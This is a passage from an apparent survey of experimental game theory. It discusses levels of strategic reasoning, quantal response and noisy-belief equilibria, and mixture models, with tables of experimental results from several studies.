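Alaoui and Penta tested the theory with 120 students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, who received no feedback until the end. They divided students by subject, into "math and sciences" and "humanities", in half of the sessions, and into "high" and "low" scorers on a test of logical puzzles in the other half. The students knew their own label and their opponent's. The researchers expected everyone to see the math and sciences students and the high scorers as more sophisticated, and these students form the "stronger" group below.

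Students played against someone from their own group, against someone from the other group, and against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing within that group. The last condition tests whether people think about what their opponent expects. The table gives the average numbers chosen, and lower numbers mean higher levels.

| | Bonus 20 | Bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger group against its own members | 17.3 | 16.8 |
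| Stronger group against the weaker group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Stronger group against numbers chosen within the weaker group | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Weaker group against its own members | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Weaker group against the stronger group | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Weaker group against numbers chosen within the stronger group | 16.9 | 15.5 |

The larger bonus lowered the average in all six comparisons, as the theory predicts. About 80 per cent of individuals' changes were also consistent with the theory. The weaker group chose lower numbers than the stronger one throughout, so a higher level is not a sign of greater skill. The most profitable numbers were usually 17 and 18.

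But a larger bonus could lower people's numbers even if they did not reason any further. In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average of 1.5 steps, a level-2 player expects an opponent to be level-0 with probability 0.4 and level-1 with probability 0.6. If these opponents choose 20 and 19, the level-2 player's expected payoffs are:

| | Choose 19 | Choose 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus 20 | 19 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 33 | 18 + 0.6 × 20 = 30 |
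| Bonus 80 | 19 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 57 | 18 + 0.6 × 80 = 66 |

This player switches from 19 to 18 without any change in depth of reasoning or beliefs. Alaoui and Penta treat the two versions of the game as equivalent because the best reply to any single number is the same in both. But the best reply can differ for a player who is unsure which number the opponent will choose. The fall in the averages is therefore good evidence that stakes affect choices, but weaker evidence that they affect depth of reasoning.

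Changing the opponent had less effect. With the smaller bonus, the stronger group's average rose from 17.3 against its own members to 17.7 against the weaker group, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The rise to 18.0 was significant at the 1 per cent level. With the larger bonus there was no clear pattern, and the weaker group did not adjust to its opponents with either bonus. Alaoui and Penta suggest that the stronger group expected the weaker one to reason just as well when enough money was at stake. The theory allows this, but it would also have allowed a difference, so here they inferred people's beliefs from the choices those beliefs are meant to explain.

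According to Alaoui and Penta, Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and Tergiman (2012) showed that people's average depth of reasoning in a beauty contest changes with their beliefs about their opponents. Georganas and colleagues found a similar effect in undercutting games but not in guessing games, so a person who adjusts to stronger opponents in one game may not do so in another.

Alaoui and Penta also tried to predict play across different games, using results that Goeree and Charles Holt had published in 2001. They made stronger assumptions here. They gave an exact formula for the value of a step of reasoning, divided the population into two types with different costs, and assumed that people know the share of each type. They set the share of less sophisticated people at 32 per cent to fit the results of one version of matching pennies, and kept it there for the other games. In another version,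 the model predicted that 84 per cent of column players would choose Left, and 80 per cent did. In a coordination game, it predicted that 34 per cent of pairs would reach the efficient equilibrium, and 32 per cent did.

These are better evidence than a separate fit for each game, because the one free number came from a different game. However, Alaoui and Penta already knew the results when they chose the formula. One of the theory's more general predictions did less well. If only payoff differences matter, adding 300 to every payoff should not change players' choices. When Goeree and Holt did this in one game, column players chose almost as before, but the share of row players choosing Top rose from 68 to 84 per cent.

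### Teaching people the game

Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020) found a way to separate the limits of a player's own reasoning from her beliefs about her opponents without changing the payoffs. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. A researcher can teach a player how to reason about the game, then let her play again against people who have not had the lesson. She should choose the same number as before if only her belief about her opponents held her back, but she may choose a lower one if she had reached her own limit.

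They gave this tutorial to 80 of the 120 students. They also ran a new experiment in which 60 students played without labels.

| Players and opponents | Average change after the tutorial |
|---|---|
| Stronger group against its own members | −0.71 |
| Stronger group against the weaker group | No significant change |
| Weaker group against its own members | −0.85 |
| Weaker group against the stronger group | −1.92 |
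| Players without labels | No significant change |

As the theory predicts, the tutorial had the largest effect on people who faced opponents they probably thought were better than themselves, and little effect on the stronger group when it faced the weaker one. People without labels behaved as if they thought they were more sophisticated than a typical opponent.

We can't tell from the averages how many people had reached their limit. A fall of 0.71 could mean that 71 out of 100 people moved down by one number, or that about 18 moved down by four. The tutorial may also have made low numbers seem like the right answer, since it explained why perfectly rational players would both choose 11. About half of the students chose 11 when they knew their opponent had also taken the tutorial. But if the tutorial simply pushed everyone towards lower numbers, it should have affected the students without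 labels too.

The same students without labels also played with a bonus of 80 against numbers that others had chosen when both bonuses were 20. They chose slightly lower numbers than when both bonuses were 20 (p = 0.054). Their numbers fell by another 0.55 when their opponents' bonus was also 80 (p = 0.023), which suggests that people consider how much their opponents have at stake. The cognitive hierarchy model could explain both changes with depth held fixed, because a level-2 player's best reply depends on their own bonus and a higher-level player would expect opponents to respond to their own bonuses too.

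Many people reached their limit in these experiments, whereas Friedenberg and Kneeland found that limited ability was not what held most people back. Both findings can be true because the researchers define ability differently. Alaoui and Penta define the limit as the number of best replies a person can think through. In an earlier paper, Friedenberg, Willemien Kets and Kneeland count any response to changes in payoffs as a sign of thought, even if it is not a best reply. Someone could think hard about how an opponent's payoffs affect the opponent's choice and still be unable to follow a long chain of best replies.

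### Dislike of uncertain beliefs

In Alaoui and Penta's theory, Ann believes that Carol reasons further than she does, but still chooses as if Carol stopped one step below Ann's own limit. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) propose that some players instead accept that they can't predict such an opponent, and so have to choose without knowing how likely each of the opponent's actions is.

Many people avoid options whose outcomes depend on unknown probabilities, a tendency known as ambiguity aversion. The 2024 paper by Cooper and colleagues includes a simple model in which ambiguity aversion makes a person's depth of reasoning inconsistent. We can illustrate the mechanism with a standard decision rule. A person considers several beliefs, works out each action's expected payoff under the belief least favourable to that action, and chooses the action for which this payoff is highest.

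In the minimum effort game from the previous section, each player receives the lower of the two numbers minus α per cent of their own number. Suppose Dan thinks his opponent may be level-0, and choose at random, or level-1, but has no idea how likely each is. If Dan's α is 20 and his opponent's is 80, a level-1 opponent would choose 120.

| Dan's choice | Expected payoff against level-0 | Payoff against level-1 | Lower of the two |
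|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| 180 | 116 | 84 | 84 |

Dan chooses 120, which also has a better worst case than any of the other numbers. The same calculation for all four versions of the game gives the following choices, again taking the lower number where two are equally good:

| Own α, opponent's α | Level-1 | Level-2 | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 80, 20 | 120 | 180 | 120 |
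| 20, 80 | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| 80, 80 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Dan looks like level-1 in the second version and level-2 in the third, although he uses the same rule and considers the same two beliefs throughout. This kind of explanation could therefore account for changes in level between nearly identical games, where it is hard to see why beliefs about opponents would change.

The rule also makes testable predictions. Dan should always choose the lower number when level-1 and level-2 disagree, and he should ignore his opponent's α when his own is 80. He would not even count as weakly consistent with level-1, because he doesn't respond to his own α when his opponent's is 80. A little over half of the participants were weakly consistent with level-1, so there can't have been many people exactly like Dan. Other sets of beliefs, or a milder dislike of ambiguity, would lead to different choices.

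This freedom matters because the explanation seems to have come after the data. In their earlier working paper, Cooper and colleagues attributed changes of level in the same people to random choice between ways of thinking about a game. A stronger test would measure each person's ambiguity aversion in a separate task, such as a choice between lotteries, and use it to predict how their level will change.

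### Learning from thousands of games

If the difficulty of a game affects how people reason, researchers need many different games to find out which features matter. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 1,208 two-player games in which each player had two actions. People could play from either side, which gave 2,416 decision problems. They recruited 4,900 people online, and the 4,673 who completed the experiment each played 20 games against changing opponents without feedback, making 93,460 choices in total.

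They trained a neural network to predict the frequency of each choice directly from the payoffs. They then measured the completeness of the other models, as defined in the first section, using random play as the naive guess and the neural network's accuracy in place of the best achievable accuracy. They tested all models on data they did not use for fitting.

| Model | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|
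| Nash equilibrium | 22 |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion, the same in every game | 82 |
| Level-2 with risk aversion, and noise that depends on the game | 96 |
| The same, but with a mix of levels that also depends on the game | 97 |

In the last two models, smaller neural networks take the payoffs as input and set two noise parameters for each game. One is for how precisely people respond to payoffs, and the other is for how precisely they expect their opponents to respond. The first averaged 9.28 and the second 1.09, so people chose as if their opponents' choices were much noisier than their own. That conflicts with QRE, in which people correctly anticipate how noisy each other's choices are.

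Allowing the mix of levels to change from game to game added only one percentage point. But the 96 per cent model already allows a kind of variation in depth, so this small gain doesn't show that depth of reasoning is nearly constant and only noise varies. If the model's level-2 players expect completely noisy opponents in some game, they best-reply to random play, as level-1 players do. The model can therefore move people between level-1 and level-2 behaviour by changing the expected noise, while still classifying them as level 2.

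To find out what makes people noisy, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that predicted the estimated precision in each game. They combined the most useful features into an index of complexity. Three were especially important:

- whether the equilibrium gives the players better payoffs than other outcomes
- how hard it is to compare the actions, because each does better in some cases and worse in others
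- how many steps of reasoning lead to the equilibrium.

The size and spread of the payoffs also mattered, as did inequality between the players.

The researchers then ran a preregistered test of the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. They could calculate a game's complexity from its payoffs before anyone played it. In more complex games, people's choices responded less strongly to differences in expected payoff. People also took longer to decide (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure that they had chosen well (0.24). These correlations are modest, since 0.23 corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in response times, but none of the other theories has passed such a clear test of predictions made in advance.

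People's behaviour can also change while their levels stay the same, because games can differ in how many steps of reasoning they require. In an experiment by Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann (listed in New Economics Papers, 2025), people decide whether to reveal private information. In theory everyone should reveal it, but some people need several steps of reasoning to see why. When the researchers let people decide in sequence or made it cheaper to reveal the information, people needed fewer steps and more of them revealed it. With both changes, almost everyone did, and a calibrated level-k model predicted the rates well.

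Zhu and colleagues' index applies to games, not people, so it can predict that choices in a difficult game will be noisier, but not which people will be more affected. Because nobody played any game more than once, the experiment also can't show how much of the noise comes from people who would choose differently if they played the same game again.

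## Variation when one person faces the same game again

A person who plays the same game twice and learns nothing in between may still choose differently, for several reasons. Their belief about the opponent may have shifted, making a different action the best reply (noise in beliefs). They may hold the same belief but slip when choosing (noise in actions, the only kind of noise in QRE). They may also vary their choices on purpose (deliberate randomisation).

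Choices alone can't show whether a person's play varies because her beliefs change, because she makes mistakes or because she randomises deliberately. Suppose Up is Ann's best reply if her opponent chooses Left more than half the time, and she chooses Up in 14 of 20 plays. She may have thought Left more likely than not on 14 occasions and less likely on six. She may have put the chance of Left at 60 per cent throughout and made six mistakes, or she may have decided to choose Up about 70 per cent of the time. Researchers can detect changes in her belief by asking for it before each play. To detect deliberate randomisation, they can show her all 20 plays on one screen, so that her belief has little time to change, or tell her how often opponents choose Left, so that she doesn't need to form a belief.

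### Paying people for their beliefs

Researchers usually pay people more for accurate beliefs. Hyndman and colleagues used a quadratic scoring rule, which deducts an amount proportional to the squared error. If Ann believes that her opponent will choose Left with probability q but reports r, her expected deduction in a game with two actions is proportional to

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²,

which is smallest at r = q. If her true belief is 70 per cent, this expression is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 50 per cent and 0.30 for a report of 100 per cent. A report of 50 per cent leads to the same deduction whatever the opponent does, so someone who dislikes risk may report a belief too close to the middle.

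Friedman and Ward (2024), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, avoided this problem with a rule that offers only one prize. Under such a rule, a computer draws a number y between 0 and 100. If Ann's report is above y, she wins the prize when her opponent chooses Left. If her report is y or below, she wins it with y per cent probability. An honest report always gives her the better of the two chances, whatever her attitude to risk.

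Even with payment, the question draws people's attention to the opponent just before they choose, so they may play differently than if nobody had asked.

### Asking for the same belief five times

Friedman and Ward used games that differ only in one payoff, X. Player 1 chooses the row, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first. Each point gives a one per cent chance of winning 10 dollars.

| | Left | Right |
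|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| Down | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

X was 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses Up half the time and player 2 chooses Left with probability 20/(20 + X), which is 20 per cent when X is 80 and 95 per cent when X is 1.

The participants, students at Columbia University and Barnard College, kept the same role throughout. They first played each game twice. Then 110 of them played each game five more times, against choices that other students had made in the first part, and stated a belief about those choices before each play. They received no feedback, and the same game never came up twice within three rounds. Because the opponents had already chosen, the correct answer for each game stayed the same.

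Changing X changes both people's beliefs and their choices, which allowed the researchers to trace two relationships. The action-map gives the probability of each choice given a person's belief. The belief-map gives the distribution of people's beliefs given the true frequency of the opponents' choices.

For each person and game, Friedman and Ward measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the five stated beliefs. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for player 1 and 21 for player 2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about ten points if the answers follow a bell curve. Average beliefs did not drift over the session, and removing any steady trend from each person's answers lowered these averages only to 21 and 18, so learning explains little of the variation. Beliefs differed even more between people than within one person.

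Variation in a person's stated beliefs about the same game predicted their choices. When someone in the role of player 2 stated a belief one point higher than their own average for that game, the probability that they chose the action favoured by the higher belief rose by between 0.4 and 1 point. Errors from carelessly reporting a steady belief should be unrelated to choices, so Friedman and Ward conclude that true beliefs vary too. This assumes that people form a belief first and then act on it. If some people choose an action first and then report a belief that justifies it, reports and choices would move together even if true beliefs did not vary.

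The belief questions changed how player 1 played. From the first part to the second, player 1's rate of choosing Up fell by 12 percentage points when X was 80 and rose by 19 when X was 5. In both cases, player 1 moved away from the level-1 action and towards the level-3 action. Player 2's choices changed less, and 54 other students who played both parts without belief questions showed no significant change in either role. So player 1's stated beliefs may differ from the beliefs player 1 acts on when nobody asks.

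### Turning off one source of noise

Friedman and Ward compared the two sources by predicting how often each person would choose each action if only their actions or only their beliefs were noisy. For noise in actions, they replaced the person's five beliefs about a game with the median belief and assumed the person replied to it with errors. For noise in beliefs, they kept all five beliefs and assumed a best reply to each. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, in percentage points.

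| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in actions only | 11 | 13 |
| Noise in beliefs only | 11 | 16 |
| Uniformly random choice | 36 | 41 |

Four people in the role of player 2 almost always chose the worse reply to their stated belief, perhaps because they were confused. Without them, the prediction errors for player 2 fall to 10 points for noise in actions and 9 for noise in beliefs. The comparison gives noise in actions a slight advantage because its prediction uses a noise parameter fitted to each person's choices, while the prediction from noise in beliefs has no such parameter.

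Friedman and Ward call the two sources equally important. The sources are equally good at predicting how often people choose each action, but we can't infer from this what share of the changes each one causes, because either can substitute for the other in these games.

### Noisy belief equilibrium

*Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) develops noisy belief equilibrium, in which players draw their beliefs at random and choose an exact best reply to them. In a QRE, by contrast, players hold correct beliefs but make errors in replying to them. Two main conditions link the beliefs in a noisy belief equilibrium to actual play. Belief responsiveness means that if opponents choose Left more often, the whole distribution of beliefs about how often they do so shifts upwards. Unbiasedness means that half of the beliefs lie above the true frequency and half below it.

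In the game with X = 80, Up is player 1's best reply if Left has a probability above 20 per cent, and Left is player 2's best reply if Up has a probability below 50 per cent. Suppose that the log-odds of each belief, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a believed probability p, equal the log-odds of the true frequency plus a standard normal error. In equilibrium, player 1 then chooses Up 65 per cent of the time and player 2 chooses Left 27 per cent of the time. When Left is played 27 per cent of the time, 65 per cent of player 1's beliefs about its probability are above 20 per cent. When Up is played 65 per cent of the time, 27 per cent of player 2's beliefs about its probability are below 50 per cent.

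A logit QRE produces the same frequencies if λ is 0.09 for player 1 and 0.17 for player 2. Friedman proved more generally that noisy belief equilibrium and regular QRE permit exactly the same choice frequencies in any two-player game where each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is mixed. Choices in one such game therefore can't show which kind of noise produced them.

Noisy belief equilibrium and logit QRE make different predictions when all payoffs grow in proportion. If we multiply every payoff by ten, the best reply to each belief stays the same, so the noisy belief equilibrium remains at 65 and 27 per cent. The logit QRE with the same λs moves to about 52 and 20 per cent, close to the Nash equilibrium. Friedman cites an experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber in which the size of the payoffs made no detectable difference in matching pennies games. Other researchers have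 found that payoff size does affect play, for example in ultimatum games, so noisy belief equilibrium is probably wrong to predict no effect at all.

The basic model of noisy belief equilibrium also cannot explain actions that are not a best reply to any belief, so a single such choice refutes it. Friedman therefore adds a version in which players occasionally choose at random.

The noise in beliefs, like the shocks in QRE, can be interpreted in two ways. One person's belief may change from play to play, or each player may stand for a population whose members hold different but steady beliefs. In the second case, each person would make the same choice when facing the game again. The equilibrium alone doesn't show which interpretation is true, but Friedman and Ward's repeated questions show variation both within and between people.

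A model with noise in both beliefs and actions would be more realistic, but it rules out much less. When X is 80, regular QRE and noisy belief equilibrium each permit 15 per cent of all possible combinations of choice frequencies. Friedman and Ward calculate that the combined model permits 51 per cent.

### Biased beliefs and the player's role

Stated beliefs allow direct tests of both theories' conditions. The conditions on actions held up fairly well. Player 2 tended to choose the action with the higher expected payoff at every level of belief, and player 1's choices fit the same rule once Friedman and Ward allowed for larger payoffs being worth less per point. Player 2 also responded to small changes in beliefs that were too far from 50 per cent for the change to alter the best reply, which a model with noise only in beliefs can't explain.

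Beliefs moved in the right direction from game to game, with one clear exception among the comparisons for player 2. Player 1's beliefs were close to the truth, but player 2's were biased in all six games. Player 2 expected mostly Up when X was large and mostly Down when X was small, although player 1 chose Up and Down about equally often.

Careless reports can't account for this bias. If true beliefs were unbiased, half of them would lie below the true frequency of Up. If reports then erred equally often in both directions, at least half of the reports of those beliefs would also lie below it, so at least a quarter of all reports would. When X was 80, far fewer than a quarter did. In their October 2019 draft, Friedman and Ward referred to systematic violations of the conditions in general and described the data with a modified cognitive hierarchy model and risk aversion. In the 2024 version,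 they reject only unbiasedness, and only for player 2.

Friedman and Ward think the two roles lead people to reason differently because only player 1 has an action with a payoff that stands out. Player 2 notices that payoff and expects player 1 to pursue it, while player 1 has to think one step further, about how player 2 will react. People in the role of player 1 did take longer to state their beliefs in every game.

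A few additional games, in which one player had an action that was best whatever the other did, gave a more direct test. Everybody stated beliefs from both positions. People in both roles thought, on average, that an opponent with such an action would take it about 85 per cent of the time. When they had such an action themselves, those in the role of player 1 thought the opponent would reply to it 56 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those in the role of player 2.

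Because the researchers assigned roles at random, experience in the roles must have caused this difference. It is less certain that the unequal payoffs were responsible. Only player 1's payoffs changed from game to game, so player 1 may have had more reason to keep thinking. Higher stakes are an unlikely explanation, since player 1 also took longer when X was below 20 and there was less to win.

### Identical, disguised and different games

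In Hyndman and colleagues' Paris experiment, 90 people played on the first day and 72 returned a day or a week later. Those who returned faced each game four times, sometimes in disguised form, and stated a belief each time.

| | Same in all four plays (%) | Expected from random answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 39 | 4 |
| Best reply to the stated belief | 49 | 31 |

The second row looks more stable than the first, but much of that stability comes from the games. If one action is the best reply to most beliefs, even a large change in belief will often leave the best reply the same.

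Hyndman and colleagues therefore also measured how far beliefs moved, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible move. The average was 0.28 between two plays of the same or an equivalent game, compared with 0.46 for random beliefs. Between consecutive different games it was 0.37, after they relabelled each opponent's actions by level. Disguising the game raised average movement within a game from 0.25 to 0.28, and a break of a day or a week raised it from 0.26 to 0.29. Neither had a significant effect on whether people changed their action. We would expect both to matter more if people had mainly been repeating remembered answers.

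Changes of action were related to both kinds of noise. The odds of a person changing their action were about twice as high if the best reply to their stated belief had changed, and about half as high if their previous choice had been a best reply.

The researchers fitted a model with two types to look for people who are stable across different games. "Stayers" hold the same underlying belief, in level-k terms, in all 12 games, while "movers" can adopt a new one for each game. In the working paper, the researchers estimated that 28.5 per cent of people were stayers, but they later lowered this to about 23 per cent. Almost all stayers believed that the three actions had probabilities of about 43, 32 and 25 per cent, which is close to the level-1 belief that all actions are equally likely.

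This is weak evidence of a stable depth of reasoning. The level-1 belief is the same in every game, so a person can hold it throughout without studying the opponent's payoffs. A stable level-2 player has to work out the level-1 action in each game, and by the model's estimates almost nobody did so consistently. Stayers chose best replies to their beliefs as often as movers did, so they were not just answering carelessly. The model also assumes that both types keep one underlying belief for all four plays of a game and report it with errors, but Friedman and Ward's results suggest that some of those errors are real changes of belief.

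### People who randomise on purpose

Agranov, Healy and Nielsen (2023), in *Stable Randomization*, asked 84 students at Ohio State University to make the same choice 20 times on one screen, with one of the 20 drawn at random for possible payment. They counted people as mixing if they chose neither option 18 times or more. The students faced four kinds of task:

- two bets on the same prize, one with a better chance of winning
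- a risky bet or a sure 15 dollars
- matching pennies against earlier players, whose overall choices they knew
- games against other people in the room.

In each of the four kinds of task, between 64 and 76 per cent of people mixed at least once. Across the tasks, 52 per cent of people mixed in all four and 17 per cent in none. If mixing in one task were unrelated to mixing in the others, we would expect about 24 per cent to mix in all four and fewer than 1 per cent in none.

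The games against earlier players rule out noise in beliefs if people believed the information they were given. In one of these games, 16 of the 20 possible opponents had chosen Left, so Up had an 80 per cent chance of paying 25 dollars and Down had a 20 per cent chance. Otherwise, either choice paid 5 dollars. Even so, 44 per cent of people mixed. In the equivalent bet without an opponent, those who mixed chose the better option an average of 15.5 times out of 20. Mixing lowered their expected payoff per choice from 21 dollars to 18.30 dollars.

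Some people might mix because they think a win for one option makes a win for the other more likely next time. In a second experiment, a single draw decided the outcome of all 20 choices, so this belief could not matter, and people mixed just as much. In a third, people made the 20 choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. The share who mixed between the better and the worse bet fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40 per cent, and stayed there when people again made all the choices on one screen. Mixing between the risky and the safe option did not fall. Some people seem to mix by mistake and stop when they consider each choice separately, while others seem to prefer to mix. The third experiment did not include games, so we don't know how many people would have stopped mixing in games.

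Deliberate randomisation makes a person's choices vary, but the tendency to randomise is a lasting difference between people. If Ann mixes in one game, she will probably mix in another, even though we can't predict her next choice. This contradicts the assumption that everyone shares the same noise parameter. People who mixed did choose an option more often when its expected value was higher, which fits one part of regular QRE.

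Showing people twenty identical choices on one screen may also encourage them to vary their answers. Friedman and Ward separated repetitions of a game to avoid this, but some of the variation they count as noise in actions may still be deliberate.

### Levels and noise estimated from choices alone

A researcher who sees only choices can easily mistake a small change of belief for a change of level. In the Paris game from the first section, a level-1 row player chooses Bottom and a level-2 row player chooses Middle. For someone who thinks Centre and Right equally likely, Bottom is the best reply if they give Left a probability below 61 per cent, and Middle is the best reply above that. If this person's belief in Left rises from 55 to 65 per cent, they appear to move from level 1 to level 2. A change of ten percentage points is less than half the average spread Friedman and Ward found when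 people stated a belief about the same game five times.

Repeated plays of the same game show how much a person's choices vary when the game doesn't change. By the repetition rates given in the first section, Hyndman and colleagues' subjects changed their type of action 34 per cent of the time within a game and 50 per cent between games. Up to two-thirds of the changes between games may therefore be variation that would have occurred even if the game had stayed the same. Cooper and colleagues had people play each version of their games only once, so this comparison can't be made with their data.

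A λ estimated from choices has a similar problem, as Friedman and Ward show with an invented example. In the game with X = 80, suppose player 1 chooses Up 60 per cent of the time and player 2 chooses Left 40 per cent of the time. Up then earns player 1 an average of 32 points and Down earns 12. Under QRE, every choice of Down is an error in responding to this difference, which implies a λ of about 0.02 for player 1. With that λ, QRE predicts that player 1 would also choose Down 40 per cent of the time in a game where Up always pays 32 and Down always pays 12. But if player 1 chose Down in the first game mainly because their beliefs about player 2 changed, they would almost always choose Up in the second game, where those beliefs don't matter.

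## Mixture models of levels and noise

A single fitted λ can also mislead because people differ in how precisely they respond to payoffs. Mixture models assume that a population contains people with different levels, different values of λ, or both. They can describe lasting differences between people, but are easy to confuse with models in which each person changes.

### Averaging over types

A finite mixture divides the population into a fixed number of types. If a share αₜ of people are of type t and choose action a with probability Pₜ(a), the population chooses a with probability Σ αₜPₜ(a). The types can be levels, or they can be kinds of preferences. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) estimates how many participants have each of several kinds of preferences. A continuous mixture replaces the shares with a density f(λ), and the population chooses a with probability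 ∫ P(a | λ) f(λ) dλ.

When one person plays several games, we have to decide whether their type stays the same. If it does, the likelihood of their choices a₁, a₂ and so on is

Σ αₜ × Pₜ(a₁) × Pₜ(a₂) × …

If they draw a new type for every game, it is

(Σ αₜPₜ(a₁)) × (Σ αₜPₜ(a₂)) × …

A mixture model implies the same choice frequencies in each game whether people keep one type or draw a new type for each game. Suppose two types are equally common, and in every game one chooses A 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The probability that someone chooses A in both of two games, however, is 0.41 if types are fixed and 0.25 if people draw new ones each time.

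We can't always work out the share of each type from choice frequencies either. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) derives the conditions under which we can, and shows that more data cannot help if the types behave too similarly. In the A/B game from the section on level-k models, levels 1 and 3 both choose A, so we could not separate them even with a million players. We could separate them in the undercutting game, where level 1 chooses 4 and level 3 chooses 2.

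### Different precisions with correct beliefs

Rogers and colleagues extend QRE to players with different λs. In heterogeneous QRE, each player i has a λ drawn from a distribution with density fᵢ. Everyone knows the distribution, but only the player knows their own λ. Three equations must hold together:

pᵢⱼ(λ) = exp(λUᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUᵢₖ)

σᵢⱼ = ∫ pᵢⱼ(λ) fᵢ(λ) dλ

Uᵢⱼ = the expected payoff of action j when the other players choose according to σ.

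Player i's probability of choosing action j depends on that player's λ. Averaging this probability over all values of λ gives the frequency that opponents face. Those frequencies determine the expected payoffs, which in turn determine the choice probabilities. If everyone has the same λ, the result is ordinary logit QRE.

In the A/B game, the advantage of A is 2 − 3p when the opponent chooses A with probability p. If half the players have a λ of 0 and half a λ of 4, the equilibrium solves

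p = ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 / (1 + e^(−4(2 − 3p))),

which gives p ≈ 0.60. The precise players choose A 70 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, but all of them correctly expect 60 per cent from a random opponent.

### Underestimating other players

Subjective QRE drops the assumption that everyone knows the distribution of λ. A player k with precision λₖ believes that player i's λ has density fᵢᵏ(λ | λₖ), and therefore expects player i to choose action j with probability

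σᵢⱼᵏ = ∫ pᵢⱼ(λ) fᵢᵏ(λ | λₖ) dλ.

Players still know how someone with any given λ would behave. They can be wrong only about how common each λ is.

Truncated QRE restricts these beliefs. A player with precision λ cannot imagine anyone with a precision above some limit θ(λ), which rises with λ. Below that limit, the player knows the relative frequencies, so if F is the true cumulative distribution, the player believes that the share of people with a precision of at most x is F(x)/F(θ(λ)), for x up to θ(λ). Rogers and colleagues find such beliefs plausible because people tend to overrate their own skill, and because someone who could work out a more precise player's choice would usually want to make the same one.

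If the precise players in the A/B example can imagine only opponents with a λ of 0, they expect those opponents to choose A half the time. They then choose A themselves 88 per cent of the time, which raises its overall frequency from 60 to 69 per cent.

Truncated QRE becomes the cognitive hierarchy model with further restrictions. The possible values of λ are 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, and a player with λ = kγ is called "level-k". Players at each level believe that everyone else is at a lower level, and they know the true relative proportions of those lower levels. As γ grows, players at every level above 0 come closer to choosing a best reply. The table shows how often players at each level choose A in the A/B game if the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5.

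| | γ = 1 | γ = 5 | γ approaching infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Level-1 | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| Level-2 | 64% | 7% | 0% |
| Level-3 | 66% | More than 99% | 100% |

The last column is the cognitive hierarchy model. Rogers and colleagues prove that the population's choice frequencies converge in this way in almost all finite games. The exceptions are games in which some level has two equally good replies, because even slight noise at lower levels can then determine which one that level chooses.

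### Seventeen games and a bet

Rogers and colleagues tested these models on data from 74 students at Caltech and UCLA, who each played 17 matrix games once. The table shows how much higher the log-likelihood of the choices was under each model than under random play. The highest possible score is 274, which a model could reach only by matching every observed frequency exactly.

| | Separate parameters for each game | Same parameters for all games |
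|---|---|---|
| QRE | 195 | 137 |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 197 | 146 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 226 | 90 |
| Truncated QRE | 236 | 165 |

Cognitive hierarchy fits better than QRE when its average level can change from game to game, but worse when the level must be the same in every game. One reason is a game in which people chose three actions 17, 20 and 63 per cent of the time. QRE predicts 11, 25 and 64 per cent with the best λ for that game, while no average level makes cognitive hierarchy fit better than random play.

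Letting λ differ between people while keeping their beliefs correct (heterogeneous QRE) made no significant difference to the fit in any single game. With the same parameters for all games, it improved the fit significantly (p < 0.001) but only a little. Truncated QRE fit considerably better with the same number of parameters. This favours the idea that people underestimate each other, although the comparison isn't perfect because heterogeneous QRE used a uniform distribution of λ and truncated QRE used a Poisson distribution.

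The estimated depth of reasoning also depends on how a model treats noise. With common parameters, the average level was 0.53 in the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.57 in truncated QRE. In the cognitive hierarchy model, only level-0 players choose at random, so the model needs many of them to account for everyone's errors.

The same students also played 25 rounds of a betting game. Player 2 sometimes knew whether a bet would win or lose, and then bet 5.5 per cent of the time when it would lose and 96.7 per cent when it would win. QRE predicted 12.9 and 78.7 per cent, because the low λ needed to explain betting under uncertainty implies too many mistakes in these easy decisions. Truncated QRE predicted 4.8 and 95.2 per cent and had the best overall fit. Heterogeneous QRE did no better than QRE because the estimated spread of λ was zero.

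All these estimates use the total number of times people chose each action. The same students played all the games, but the researchers did not use information about which choices came from the same student. Their evidence for differences in precision therefore comes from how the totals are distributed across actions, and it would be the same if each student had drawn a new λ for every game.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, found no detectable effect of payoff size in their matching pennies experiment, but logit QRE fit the data significantly better when players could have different λs. According to Rogers and colleagues, players in that version of the model think everyone else has the same λ as they do. Logit QRE with different λs still predicts an effect of payoff size, because multiplying all payoffs by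 ten is equivalent to multiplying every λ by ten. But the effect can be small if most people either choose at random or almost always choose the best reply.

### When the fitted λ changes but nobody does

A researcher who fits a single λ to a mixed population can get different estimates in different games even though each person's λ stays the same. Suppose half the people have a λ of 0 and half have a λ of 4, and everyone chooses between two options.

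| Payoff difference | Better option chosen, λ = 0 (%) | Better option chosen, λ = 4 (%) | Whole population (%) | Single fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 73 | 62 | 1.88 |
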